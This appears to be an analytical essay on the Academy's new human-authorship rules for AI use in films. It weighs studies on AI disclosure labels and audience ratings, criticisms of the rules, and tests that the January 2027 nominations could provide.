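The research company MediaScience showed 900 people in the US a video advertisement with one of four AI labels or no label. Among people who saw no label, 63% liked the advertisement, compared with 69% or 70% for the three text labels and 56% for an icon. Marketing Dive reports that 60% wanted disclosure when AI simulates a human. New York has required such disclosure in advertisements with synthetic performers since June 2026.

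These differences may well be due to chance. Five equal groups would have had about 180 people each, and a seven-point gap between groups of that size is not unusual. MediaScience also ran the study with its own AI video platform, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*, so it had a commercial reason to welcome the result.

MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes eight studies, using data from Meta and experiments, in which disclosing the use of AI in real advertisements reduced click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. People assumed that less effort had gone into the advertisement and that the product was worse. The effect was stronger for handmade goods. A drama marketed on a great performance is more like a handmade product than a mass-produced one, so an AI label might hurt it more than it hurts the average advertisement.

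Suspecting that an image is AI-generated can lower people's opinion of the outlet that published it, even without a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, but many people wrongly believed that the real photograph was synthetic. Those who thought they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter or rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was real. Because the researchers controlled only which image people saw, some of that gap may come from people who distrust the news anyway. Labels reduced the gap modestly and did little to correct mistaken beliefs.

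If film audiences behave similarly, they may start to suspect that actors' genuine performances are AI-generated. The Academy could help, because a nomination would be a credible sign that a human gave the performance. But very few films receive nominations, and a nomination wouldn't show how much software had altered the performance.

An Oscar nomination is a label that can change how people rate a film. HEC Paris' *When Oscar Nominations Make Audiences Harsher* (2026) describes a study by Rossi and Schleef of 427 nominated films, whose average rating on the site MovieLens fell from 3.84 to 3.70 stars after nomination. Some of the fall occurred because nominations attracted different viewers. But the researchers still found some disappointment when they compared people with similar tastes who saw the same film before and after its nomination, when only expectations of the film had changed.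 An AI label could plausibly also lower a film's ratings by changing what viewers look for. The best test would be to show the same film to randomly chosen audiences with different labels.

### Criticisms of the rules

Binns and Thomas point out that most AI in mainstream films is invisible to audiences. Software breaks scripts down into production requirements, plans shoots, models budgets, cleans up sound and makes first-pass edits. Companies also use it to help decide which films to make. The new rules affect none of this. Binns and Thomas still think it is reasonable to keep the most visible creative work human, and they say this position has broad support, though they cite no survey. They are right that a rule can be worthwhile without covering everything. They are less convincing when they call the rules "about disclosure as much as eligibility", since a producer doesn't have to disclose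 anything until the Academy asks.

An award for human work can continue while many of the jobs around it disappear. Avid's digital editing software arrived in 1989 and, within a few years, all but eliminated the older editing suites and the skilled labour that went with them. The Academy gave an editing award throughout that period.

Critics can also reasonably say that the rules reward producers for keeping quiet about AI, and public anger adds to the incentive. In June 2026, unions called Martin Scorsese's promotion of a generative AI company a betrayal, according to Novinky.cz's *„Je to zrada.“ Odbory cupují oscarového filmaře za podporu AI* (2026). If a director of his standing gets that reaction, a first-time director will probably keep quiet about using AI. The Academy's defenders can reply that producers were hiding AI use before the rules existed, and that a missing lead actor is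 hard to hide from an entire crew. That reply works for acting, but a screenwriter working alone can use a chatbot without anyone on the crew knowing. Compulsory disclosure, as at the Golden Globes, would address the problem better.

The rules also seem unfair to other crafts. An effects artist or a composer can lose work to AI just as an actor can, but the Academy has set no human-authorship condition for their awards. The older definition of animation gives animators some protection. Some animation festivals are going further, and *Annecy, Ottawa, Manchester Programmers Weigh In On GenAI* (Gaur, 2026) reports that Manchester's has moved to ban generative AI entries. The best defence of the difference is that a ban on generated material would be easy to write for acting but could disqualify half the field in visual effects, where artists have used automated tools for decades.

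Some influential filmmakers want finer distinctions between kinds of AI use. The producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, have organised private meetings on AI since November 2023, according to Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*. In August 2026, after an event with 120 participants, the group proposed a set of categories. One of them, "Human Generative Workflows", covers generative tools that stay under detailed human creative control. That could give the effects and music branches a condition of their own that restricts AI without banning it. But a committee would still need evidence of who controlled what, and the group included technology executives who would benefit from a respectable category for their products. Rushfield attended the meetings himself, so his account of them isn't detached.

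The rules place a burden on low-budget filmmakers, but it is easy to exaggerate. A small production might use AI because it cannot afford another actor. It may also lose more by missing a nomination, because small films have the most to gain from the publicity. *Past Lives* went from 5 cinemas to 188 after the 2024 nominations announcement. But a low-budget film with human actors and a human writer has little to prove under the rules. Campaign costs are a much bigger obstacle. The money Netflix spent campaigning for *Roma* would pay for several independent films.

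The Academy has also acted against a threat that has not reached its awards, since neither Tilly Norwood nor the generated Val Kilmer has a role to enter this season. Entertainment unions, by contrast, want the public to focus on harm that AI is already doing, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Labor Heritage Foundation's *WHAT WE'RE READING* (2026). Their concern is mostly about work, and a rule about nominations does little for someone who has already lost a job.

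The Academy still had good reason to act early. If it had waited until an AI version of a beloved dead actor was a favourite for Best Actor, any new rule would have looked like an attack on one film and one grieving family. The actress Demi Moore, a member of the 2026 Cannes jury, said that fighting AI is "a battle that we will lose" and that finding ways to work with it is more valuable. The Academy's rules are compatible with that view, because AI studios such as Fable, which object to being shut out of competition, can still release their films and sell tickets.

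### What the January 2027 nominations could show

Some of these predictions will soon face a test.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules will exclude almost nobody this season | No reported AI ruling against a serious acting or writing contender | The Academy removes a contender over AI |
| Voters will reject generated films even where the rules allow them | No nominations for *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | A nomination for directing, adapted screenplay or visual effects |
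| Openness about AI costs a film votes | Films that discussed their AI use do worse than forecasters expected | They do as well as expected or better |
| Nominations still move ticket sales between films | The Best Picture nominees' share of sales jumps by about four points | Their share follows its earlier trend |

The first result will be hard to interpret, because a season without rulings could mean that nobody broke the rules or that nobody was caught. The third result will depend on a handful of films, which might disappoint for reasons unrelated to AI.

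The nominations can't show whether the rules have saved any jobs. Even a few hundred extra jobs on prestige films would be hard to detect in US film employment, which changed by 3,600 in June alone. Actors' contracts would be better evidence of the rules' effects. If agents start winning clauses that protect a client's Oscar eligibility from changes made with AI, the rules will have altered how at least some films treat their actors.
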